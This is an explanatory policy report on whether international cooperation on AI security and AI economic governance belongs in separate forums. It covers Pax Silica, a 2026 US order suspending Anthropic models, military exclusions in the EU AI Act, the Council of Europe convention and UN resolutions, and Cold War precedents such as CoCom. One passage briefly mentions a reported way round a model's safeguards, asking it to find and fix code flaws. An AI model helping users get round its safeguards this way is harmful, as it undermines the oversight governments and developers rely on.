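# Dividing AI security cooperation and AI economic governance between separate international forums

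## What is being divided, and which bodies handle each part today

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through two sets of international bodies. Defence alliances and intelligence partnerships handle military and security matters, while trade organisations, the European Union (EU) and several looser groups handle markets, investment and product rules. In June 2026 the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led economic partnership on AI supply chains. The National reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) that a US Commerce Department security order was at the time barring all foreign nationals from the newest models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government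 did not lift the controls until 30 June.

The two decisions did not formally contradict each other. The *Pax Silica Declaration* includes frontier models among the supply-chain layers on which its signatories want to cooperate, but it promises only that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access. When The National asked about the order, a State Department representative replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies are compatible. Even if they are, the declaration contains no procedure for connecting an economic promise with a security decision that undercuts it.

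One option is to make the separation deliberate, leaving the security of the strongest models to a defence alliance such as NATO and writing the economic rules in another forum. Another is to stop separating the two. Both options have precedents, but applying either to AI raises problems.

### The terms

Security cooperation means joint work on defence, intelligence, cyber defence and the prevention of dangerous transfers or incidents. Economic governance means shared rules on trade, investment, product safety, competition and market access. Most issues fall clearly under one or the other, but export controls do not. They are legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons, so they restrict trade, usually for security reasons.

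The word "safety" causes a different sort of confusion because officials use it in two senses. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, called for AI systems that suit the age of the child using them, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That is product safety, which belongs with economic governance. Officials also use the word when they worry that a model might help an intruder break into a power company's network, which is a matter for security cooperation.

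Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No agreed threshold defines the category, and a model can drop out of it without changing if a rival developer releases something better. Tanner and colleagues note that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", so a partner government cannot count on knowing how the United States makes that decision.

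American texts are harder to interpret since September 2026 because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, not specifically a machine smarter than humans. *Secure Foundations* (2026), Tulsa Today's reprint of a November 2026 declaration, includes a footnote explaining that some signatories use the term to refer to artificial intelligence.

### Why AI fits the postwar pattern badly

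After the Second World War, Western states assigned defence and trade to different institutions. NATO, which twelve states founded in 1949, handled collective defence. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, governed world trade, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded it in 1995 with a stronger procedure for settling disputes. In Western Europe, the European Community built a common market and left its members' defence largely to NATO. This division worked tolerably because officials could tell most military goods, such as tanks, from civilian ones, such as butter, by looking at them, and could assign them to different ministries. For goods that were harder to sort, governments kept lists of dual-use items (usable for both civilian and military purposes), and GATT had a security exception, a clause that lets a state depart from trade rules to protect essential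 security interests.

A frontier model is hard to sort that way. Officials could often separate older dual-use goods by specification, for example by requiring a licence only for machine tools above a certain precision. A model may have nothing comparable to measure, because the same trained parameters can draft a contract, plan a supply convoy and look for holes in software. Anthropic described a very small-scale example of this overlap. As the company understood it, the government was worried in June about a way round the model's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking it to read a body of code and fix the flaws. People who defend computer systems do this every day, and an attacker would want the same list of flaws. The task is the same in both uses, however dangerous the model was, which outsiders cannot judge from this exchange because Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting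 the technique as harmless and the government's letter gave no details.

Private firms build these models, which is a second departure from the postwar arrangement. Governments built and owned the first nuclear weapons, whereas a frontier model is a commercial product that may have hundreds of millions of customers before any army signs a contract. Even the US government's early access to new models is voluntary. The June executive order asks developers for up to 30 days of access before release and disclaims any power to license or to require permission, according to Tanner and colleagues. The G7 hosts in Évian responded to the firms' role by inviting executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with the leaders. Because treaties bind states, an alliance can reach decisive know-how held by a company only through the government with jurisdiction over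 that company, and that government may have its own commercial reasons to go slowly.

AI computing power is concentrated in two countries. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI that give the United States roughly 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving about a tenth for all other countries combined. These figures measure installed computing power, not talent or chipmaking, where Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter a great deal. Still, this concentration explains why a purely economic forum has so little leverage. Trade bargaining presumes that each side can withhold something the others want. When nearly all the strongest models come from two countries, a security decision in either one is also a decision about market access for everyone else, and the WTO has no part in making it.

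### The bodies now active

The table lists the main forums, meaning standing settings in which governments negotiate or decide together, from treaty organisations to informal clubs. The last column is a judgement about where each body's work on AI mostly falls, though few of these bodies would describe themselves that way.

| Body | Members | Official remit | Does it bind? | Side of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
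| NATO | 32 states in Europe and North America | Collective defence | The treaty does; its AI strategy does not | Security |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | Sharing of intelligence | Terms largely secret; its public advice on AI does not bind | Security |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US; the EU takes part | No charter; leaders choose the agenda | No | Both, with more on the economic side |
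| OECD | Mostly high-income market economies | Economic policy advice and standards | Its AI principles do not | Economic |
| WTO | More than 160 governments | Trade rules and trade disputes | Yes | Economic |
| EU | 27 European states | Single market, with many other common policies | Yes, including its AI Act | Mainly economic |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Its AI convention binds states that ratify it | Neither; its subject is rights |
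| UN | 193 states | Peace and security, development, human rights | Security Council decisions can; its AI dialogue does not | Both, in separate processes |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026 | Supply chains for AI, chips and minerals | No | Both, under an economic heading |
| US–China dialogue | Two | Talks on AI between the two governments | No | Both |

Tanner and colleagues' count for Pax Silica may already be out of date, because Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that his country planned to join (Daily Baltic, *Budrys*, 2026).

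Political scientists call an assortment like this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping bodies that govern one subject with no body in charge of the rest. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would end up with one. A year earlier, the founders of OpenAI had proposed a single agency for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General backed the idea, but it lost momentum within months because the problems, players and rivalries were too varied for one institution. So far the paper's prediction has held, and so has its warning about gaps. Going by their public texts, none of the ten bodies obliges its members to cooperate on the security of frontier AI as such. The binding obligations in the table come from treaties that predate the technology or from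 laws about markets or rights.

### Three ways to draw the line

"Separate forums" can mean a split by subject, by membership or by ministry, so people who say they support separate forums may well want different arrangements.

A split by subject limits what a body may discuss, usually through a scope clause, which sets out what an agreement or body covers and excludes. Even without such a clause, organisations tend to approach a new technology in terms of their existing work. *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, reviews 714 policy documents that the UN, NATO, the WTO and the OECD issued between 2016 and March 2024. In the early years, the UN treated AI as a question of development, NATO as one of security, the WTO as one of trade and the OECD as one of policy coordination. The paper concludes that these approaches complement each other. That reading is generous, because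 the documents are what the organisations chose to publish about themselves, and organisations rarely publish their disputes over who is responsible for what. Security concerns also appear in the WTO documents, which already list AI and robotics among the critical technologies over which members claim legitimate national interests.

The EU divided cooperation by subject when it joined Pax Silica. Agence Europe reported in *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* that the Commission had assured member states that participation would not affect the Union's own rules on export controls and foreign investment screening. In effect, the EU would cooperate on supply chains but keep its most security-sensitive instruments out of the discussion.

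The work can be divided by membership. The Carnegie Endowment counts selectivity among the advantages of a regime complex, because some tasks need every state and others are feasible only in a small group that shares values, has the relevant technology or can move fast. Changing a body's members also changes what it discusses, whatever the agenda says. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first. A forum of 193 governments will therefore spend much of its time on access and training, whereas a group of five governments that share intercepted communications will not, even if both meetings are titled "AI security".

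A split by ministry divides the work according to which officials run it. Outsiders notice this split least, but it may matter most from day to day, because officials bring their own contacts, clearances and habits of secrecy. The official who signed the Pax Silica initiative for the EU and its author on the American side both work outside defence ministries. Roberto Viola, the EU signatory, heads the Commission's department for communications networks and technology, and Jacob Helberg, the American author, is the under secretary of state for economic affairs.

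A body's name is a poor guide to whether it handles security or economics, though. The US Commerce Department, a trade ministry, imposed the security measure on Anthropic in June; a US official confirmed to Bloomberg for *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the department had sent the order. Lithuania's foreign minister discussed supply chains and minerals, the main concerns of Pax Silica, with an official of the US National Security Council. Three agencies lead the American scheme for early access to frontier models: the Treasury, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the civilian agency for cyber defence.

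These splits need not coincide. Pax Silica restricts its membership and economic officials run it, but it hardly separates security from economics by subject. Its founding declaration refers to strengthening "economic and national security cooperation". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs places the initiative under economic security, a label that could cover either subject, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). For ten participants, including the United States, Japan, India and the United Kingdom, dividing the subject is no longer the stated aim. In their San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, as published by Tulsa Today, they hold that the security of their peoples "cannot be separated from the security of our economies". They also propose a working group on the security and resilience of SI alongside others on adoption and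 supply chains. No EU country signed the declaration.

### What states do with several forums

Where several bodies overlap, a government can go forum shopping, taking a matter to whichever body is most likely to give the result it wants. It can also create a new one. Helberg told the *Financial Times* that Pax Silica grew out of a belief that groups such as the G7 and the G20 were ill suited to the task, and he presented it as an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. The Polish outlet XYZ relayed his remarks in *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. China is also setting up a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish it, with a tentative seat in Shanghai, according to Tanner and colleagues.

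Issue linkage means that a state makes cooperation on one subject depend on cooperation on another. The EU used a mild form of it when joining Pax Silica. Agence Europe reported that the Commission told member states it was joining on the understanding that an EU–US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, and that it would ask Washington to confirm this access without any export restrictions. This was an expectation rather than a condition of joining. Setting a condition would have meant asking economic officials at the State Department for a promise about export controls, which the Commerce Department administers.

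## How treaties, laws and UN resolutions exclude military AI

When the EU joined Pax Silica, its member states relied on the Commission's assurance that export controls would stay out of the arrangement. Drafters of treaties and laws usually put such a separation in writing, through a scope clause. The EU, the Council of Europe and the UN General Assembly have all done this for AI, adopting rules or creating bodies for civilian AI and leaving military uses to others. Talks on military uses have so far produced principles and debates but no treaty.

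A scope clause goes further than the WTO's security exception. If a use falls outside a law's scope, the state has no rule to depart from and nothing to justify.

### What a clause can test

A clause can exclude military AI based on a system's purpose, its user or the type of technology. A clause based on purpose treats a contractor running targeting software the same way as an army running it. But purposes can change quickly, and officials often have to rely on what the seller or buyer tells them. The user's identity is easier to check, but a clause that exempted every defence ministry would also exempt the software a ministry uses to book meeting rooms, while leaving the contractor's targeting software under civilian rules.

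A technology test lets officials examine an object without considering anyone's intentions. Governments have long drawn up arms lists this way, including the one behind the arms exemption in the Treaty of Rome. The method works badly for AI, as the UN talks on autonomous weapons show. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions from those talks. The United States proposed to cover systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and critics objected that this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations, which leaves out most of what armies now use. The paper proposes requiring extra oversight for systems that depend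 on machine learning and contribute to decisions about lethal force. That is partly a purpose test, and it is hard to see how a workable definition could avoid one.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act excludes military AI according to its purpose. The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the civil-society legal centre ECNL, quotes this wording and asks for it to be clearer. The exclusion grew during the negotiations. Paragraph 3, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, now excludes systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies to systems "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well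 as armed forces. The paragraph also protects member states' powers over national security.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, wanted the national security exclusion stated explicitly. A Council note on the final compromise records that the text now makes the exclusion clear and that negotiators adjusted the wording to match other recent laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act.

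*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state, and by noting that defence policy is subject to public international law. A provider that sells one system for both defence and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although a ministry's defence use of that system stays outside it. If an army's system moves to civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies and whoever uses the system for the new purpose must make sure that it complies. "Exclusively" therefore refers to a particular sale or use rather than to a permanent status of the product.

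The scope of the exclusion is still uncertain. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission wants the exclusions read narrowly. The Court might agree. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is ordinary police business, and that the exception contradicts the Court's earlier case law. In 2020, for example, the Court held that EU privacy law applied when a government ordered telecoms companies to hand over data for national security purposes.

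The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended other parts of Article 2 of the AI Act but left the military exclusion unchanged.

### Whether the exclusion covers the model

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission explains in its answers to companies that a model is a component that becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The legislators separated the two concepts for legal certainty, according to recital 97, quoted in *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models*.

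The military exclusion refers only to "AI systems", while the same article's exclusions for scientific research and pre-release testing refer to "AI systems or AI models". On the ordinary reading, the military exclusion covers the finished system but not the model inside it. A company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market keeps its duties for that model even if an army is among its customers.

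A model built solely for a country's armed forces may still be exempt, for two reasons. The sentence protecting national security powers is not limited to AI systems, so a government could argue that it also covers such a model. The negotiators also aligned the exclusion with laws on connected products and data, where the distinction between model and system does not arise, so they may have omitted models by accident. Neither argument does much to exempt a model that is also sold to the public. Whether a model supplied only to a defence ministry is exempt remains open until the Court rules.

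The EU AI Act excludes military uses, but some of the duties it places on model providers concern security. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must manage that risk, and the Commission's guidance has them consider the model's autonomous capabilities. The EU is therefore supervising some of the security of frontier AI through a law about its internal market.

### The Council of Europe convention

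The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 treats defence and national security differently, and its clause on defence reads, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The organisation's 1949 founding statute contains almost the same sentence, so the negotiators were following an old limit on what the organisation may do.

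The exclusion for national security is optional. A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A state may therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence services.

The convention's requirements also depend on who is acting, though it does not use this distinction to exclude armies. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private firms, states must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, but they have considerable freedom in how they do so.

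"Relating to" is broader than the EU's "exclusively for". Software that sorts job applications for civilian posts in a defence ministry could well count as a matter relating to national defence, but a narrow reading of the AI Act would still treat it as an ordinary recruitment tool.

### The two tracks at the United Nations

The General Assembly excluded military AI from its first general resolution on AI, 78/265 of March 2024, by specifying that the resolution referred to "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set the same limit on two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body can impose rules, so the limit affects what the panel may study and what governments may put on the Dialogue's agenda.

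Tanner and colleagues report that the panel has 40 members and that security is one of its seven subjects. Participants in a July discussion of its first report thought it had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The panel can examine whether a model helps criminals attack a power grid, but not what happens when an army uses the same model to choose targets, and the military track has no scientific panel of its own. Diplomats do not always respect this limit. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Global Dialogue in July 2026. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, the last session for which it currently has a mandate.

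The military track began in December 2024 with UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A follow-up resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 rather than negotiations. The Assembly also adopted its first resolution on AI and nuclear risks in 2025 (Ariga, *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, 2026). The Security Council held high-level debates on AI in 2023 and 2025 but adopted no resolution on AI in warfare.

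States have discussed autonomous weapons separately since 2014, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. When Ariga wrote in March 2026, the states' group of experts had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is or what to prohibit. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its mandate requires it to report to the convention's review conference in late 2026. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year.

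The Netherlands and South Korea started a further process outside the UN, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Firms, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, and the results are voluntary. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, put the subject on the political agenda, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". According to Ariga, more than 60 states endorsed the outcomes of those meetings. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not sign.

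Some of that reluctance may be about the venue. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that the UN's disarmament research institute ran before the Spanish summit. It reports that many states would rather hold intergovernmental discussions inside the UN. They thought REAIM could offer practical guidance, provided it did not compete with UN processes.

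### One model under every clause

Suppose an American company sells a general-purpose model to the public in the EU. It also licenses the model to the defence ministry of an EU country that has ratified the Council of Europe convention. A contractor then adapts it to help pick targets.

| Stage | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | UN panel and Dialogue | Military talks and REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
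| On public sale | Applies to the model and to products built on it | Applies; the state decides how to deal with private firms | May study and discuss it | Not their subject |
| Licensed to the ministry | Stops for defence uses; the company's duties for the model continue | Stops | Stop for military uses | May discuss it; nothing binds |
| Adapted for targeting | Does not apply to the targeting system; the company's duties for its original model continue | Does not apply | Outside their mandate | May discuss it; the autonomous-weapons talks also do if the system can attack without an operator |

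The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a publicly sold model as placed on the market whether the company delivers it by download, through a cloud service or as part of an application. The duties for models began in August 2025, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on sale when the duties began. Transparency rules for products such as chatbots took effect on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed by 16 months the duties for high-risk uses, which include many recruitment tools.

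Once the company licenses the model to the ministry, whether the Act covers the ministry's use depends on the task. Using the model to plan supply convoys is outside the Act. If the personnel department uses it to rank applicants for civilian jobs, the purpose is hardly "exclusively" defence, and the high-risk rules would probably apply once they take effect. This makes little difference to the company, because its duties for the model are the same in both cases.

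A contractor that adapts the model for targeting may not count as the provider of the adapted version under EU law. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that under Commission guidance of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only in limited circumstances. The suggested threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adapting a large model for a specialised task normally takes far less. In that case, nobody would have a duty under EU law to show that the targeting works, because the contractor would owe no duties as a model provider, the targeting system would be outside the Act, and the American company would answer only for the model it released.

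One such adaptation is Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built from Meta's publicly available Llama model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as a system demonstrated for command, targeting and drafting reports.

The law of armed conflict still governs attacks at this stage, so a commander can break the law by attacking civilians. Most states have also accepted a treaty duty to review new weapons before using them. The ministry will have procurement rules, and the supplier's contract may forbid certain uses. But according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, no binding international standard sets out how armies should design, validate or deploy AI. The commander's government has no shared test for whether the software was reliable enough to use.

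### Uses that no forum takes up

Intelligence work is the clearest gap. The EU AI Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention lets states leave out national security, but the UN's substitute track covers only the military domain. A civilian intelligence agency's use of a model to search intercepted messages is therefore outside the AI Act, may be outside the convention, and does not obviously belong in the military talks. The UN's civilian bodies could in theory discuss it because the agency is not military, but governments have little reason to raise their own spying there. Human rights law and national surveillance laws still apply, but no international forum is responsible for working out what they require when an agency uses AI.

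Existing forums have no binding rules for the military use of ordinary civilian AI products. The AI Act does not cover an officer's use of an unmodified commercial assistant to plan an operation. The autonomous-weapons talks do not cover it either, because the assistant is not a weapon. REAIM and the newer UN exchanges can discuss such use, but states may ignore the results.

Military technology also moves into civilian use, where the AI Act applies, but perhaps too late. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* points out that a system developed only for military purposes will not have gone through the Act's conformity assessment, which checks matters such as risk management and data governance. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told the outlet that by then regulators could no longer fully examine how developers had collected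 data and trained the models. Gambula, also quoted there, objected that defence systems already face procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory". Both may be right, because a certificate that a system works on a battlefield is evidence of care but is not meant to show that the system treats asylum seekers fairly.

The line between civilian and military AI is unclear for border control. The European Commission cites it as an example of a high-risk civilian use. Afina reports that participants at the Latin American consultation before REAIM widened the discussion from the military to policing, border security and organised crime because of the region's security situation. The same surveillance system could therefore be a regulated product in Europe and a topic for talks on military AI in Latin America.

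### Would states have agreed without the exclusions?

Critics have objected to the exclusions from the start. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, published by Carnegie Europe, acknowledged that member states justified excluding military AI from the AI Act by their sovereign right to protect national security. But she argued that purely national control was becoming hard to defend, because the effects of military AI cross borders and EU countries already pool defence money through the European Defence Fund. The fund's 2021 regulation strengthens her second argument. It bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, with an exception for some defensive work, so EU governments have already accepted a binding condition on military AI when a grant depended on it.

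Defenders of the exclusions usually argue that states would never have signed without them. This argument is weaker for the EU, because member states do not sign regulations and a qualified majority can outvote a reluctant government. A better argument for the EU's exclusion is that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and the AI Act is mainly a market law. The usual argument is more convincing for the Council of Europe and the UN, though there is no way to verify that negotiations would have failed without the exclusions.

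REAIM is the nearest thing to a test, because its text on military AI imposes no legal obligation, and fewer than half of the governments present endorsed it in 2026. If voluntary principles lose that much support, a binding military chapter in a general AI treaty would probably have lost more. However, Ariga attributes the hesitation partly to fear of falling behind competitors and partly to uncertainty about relations with Washington or Beijing, which might have put governments off almost any text that winter. The reply also explains only why negotiators left military AI out of the civilian agreements, not why the separate talks still have no binding result after twelve years.

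Civilian rules can affect armed forces even when a law firmly excludes military AI. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* describes the boundaries as porous at best and identifies three ways in which civilian regulation reaches defence. It can change which products companies offer, and a ministry cannot license a model that its maker has withdrawn or never built. It can add cost or risk to developing defence systems. Judges who interpret civilian laws can also narrow what defence and security agencies may do. The paper is a warning to the defence community and does not measure the size of these effects. The EU's AI Act provides a concrete example of how courts could matter. If the Court of Justice brings the Act's exclusion into line with its earlier case law, the Act could apply to some private suppliers to security agencies.

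## Earlier divisions between defence and trade, 1949 to the 1990s

Long before AI, Western governments had trouble keeping civilian rules and military work apart. From 1949 they divided defence from trade in three areas: the building of NATO and the European Community, controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, and nuclear energy. In all three, most disputes concerned dual-use goods.

### NATO and the common market

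NATO's founders left room for an economic role. Article 2 of the alliance's founding treaty commits members to "seek to eliminate conflict in their international economic policies" and to encourage economic collaboration. Canada insisted on the article, as CEPA's *The Money War* recounts. The United States was less enthusiastic. According to NATO's *Report of the Committee of Three*, American negotiators argued in 1949 that a political side could distract the alliance from defence.

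NATO members made little use of Article 2. On 7 May 1956, a British MP complained that nobody had done anything since 1951 to extend NATO's non-military activities. The minister, Anthony Nutting, replied that members had done a great deal under Article 2 (Hansard, 1956). Two days earlier, the alliance's governing council had asked the foreign ministers of Canada, Italy and Norway how to extend cooperation beyond the military. Their report of December 1956 was closer to the MP's view. The three ministers, known as the Three Wise Men, found the alliance hesitant on economic matters because its members did not want to duplicate the work of other organisations.

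The ministers wrote that governments could no longer safely keep the civil and military sides of security in "watertight compartments", but their recommendations kept the institutions apart. They saw no significant new economic work that NATO itself needed to do, and they advised members against acting as a bloc inside economic organisations, since this would alienate friendly governments. Members would instead discuss in NATO any economic issue with political or defence implications, then act on their own or through other bodies. Any member could also bring to NATO an economic dispute that was making too little progress elsewhere. A part-time Committee of Economic Advisers would prepare the discussions. Governments would normally send it officials who worked mainly on other economic organisations, and these officials would link the two sides by attending both.

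This arrangement depended on governments raising matters they might prefer to keep quiet. In October 1956, while the ministers were still working, Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt without warning NATO or the United States. The two governments had cited a threat to European industry and oil supplies, the kind of mixed economic and security issue that the ministers wanted members to discuss. The new committee started in 1957, but according to NATO's account, members still withheld controversial issues from the Council.

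France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had meanwhile pooled their coal and steel industries and then tried to put defence under similar institutions. In 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with a common army. The French National Assembly refused to ratify it in August 1954, because many deputies feared German rearmament or did not want to give up national control of the army. West Germany rearmed inside NATO instead, and the six went back to integrating their economies.

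Their next project, the common market, was so broad that it needed an exemption for arms. In *The Brussels Report* (1956), the Intergovernmental Committee on European Integration held that the common market must affect all economic activities, which would have included making weapons. The six wrote the exemption into Article 223 of the 1957 Treaty of Rome, now Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of and trade in arms, munitions and war material. Those measures must not harm competition in products not intended for specifically military purposes. In 1958 the member states' governments drew up a list of the arms that the exemption covers.

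The condition about competition made it unclear whether the exemption covered dual-use goods. Italy, for example, bought helicopters from the Italian manufacturer Agusta for many years without inviting competing bids, and defended the practice by citing the arms exemption. Some were for the armed forces, but others were for civilian services such as the forestry corps. In 2008, when the exemption was half a century old, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy because it found that the civilian use was certain and the military use only possible.

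This division lasted, which is a point in favour of separate forums. The six could build a common market without first agreeing on an army, and the failure of the European Defence Community suggests that linking the two might have made both fail. But the arms exemption mainly concerned the market inside Europe, so governments used another body to decide whether a firm could sell a civilian machine to a Soviet shipyard.

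### CoCom, between the alliance and the market

NATO members expected to face larger Soviet forces and decided in the early 1950s to rely on better technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) argues that this choice committed the alliance to controlling exports of dual-use goods, since selling them to the Soviet side would erode the advantage.

Governments coordinated the controls outside NATO, in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in January 1950. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a note from the early 1980s released in 2008, calls it "NATO's economic counterpart". CoCom's members at that time were Japan and all the NATO states except Iceland and Spain. Spain joined later in the decade and Australia in 1989.

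Keeping CoCom outside NATO had practical advantages. Japan could take part without joining an Atlantic alliance, and France stayed in CoCom after leaving NATO's integrated military command in 1966. The committee had no treaty and perhaps no written founding agreement, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would have to defend the embargo in public.

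American aid helped hold the committee together at first. In 1949, US aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, and under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods could lose their aid. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Members stayed anyway, partly because they found CoCom useful. OTA suggests, for instance, that the embargo list gave Japan a convenient reason to refuse if China pressed it for strategic goods.

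CoCom had one list for weapons, another for nuclear materials and equipment, and an industrial list for dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers. Members argued mainly about the industrial list, where each entry could mean a lost sale for an exporter, and seldom about the other two. According to one estimate reproduced by OTA, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 170 by August 1954. In 1976 it had 149.

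A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country asked its government to seek an exception. Representatives met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and approval had to be unanimous. Members approved most of them. In 1977 they rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. American firms were also the largest source of requests, because the United States led in computers, which were among the goods most often on the list.

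Decisions had to be unanimous, so every member had a veto, and a slow reply could harm an exporter almost as much as a refusal. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days. US auditors who checked 76 requests from 1977 found that the United States delayed more often and for longer than its partners, and that some American officials did not know about the deadline. Some allied officials and businessmen suspected that the delays were a deliberate attempt to hold up competitors, while others blamed a cumbersome bureaucracy. The auditors' findings fit bureaucratic slowness better but do not rule out deliberate delay.

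The United States also required foreign firms to get its permission before reselling certain American goods. A French company could therefore need an American licence as well as CoCom's approval. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, notes that no other member imposed such controls and that some allies thought they infringed their sovereignty.

Governments could avoid these arguments by not submitting sales for approval. Wrubel describes a 1976 case in which an American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused a licence, then reversed its decision because a French supplier was already selling comparable machines. CoCom rejected the American request because France, which had never sought approval for its own sales, would not admit to them, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

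### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom's best-known failure was not stopping the sale to the Soviet Union of machine tools that could cut quieter submarine propellers. A Soviet spy ring in the US Navy, led by John Walker, had warned Moscow that the Americans could track its submarines by their propeller noise, and Soviet buyers then looked abroad for the tools. They reached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba electronics group, through a small Japanese trading firm, and in 1981 it agreed to sell them four large milling machines. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls and software.

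CoCom prohibited selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement, and Toshiba's machines had nine. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, while Kongsberg told Norway's trade ministry that its equipment was for less sophisticated machinery. Both ministries approved the exports, and because the declared machines were within the limit, CoCom's members had no exception to consider. The nine-axis machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, and Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines disguised as drilling equipment.

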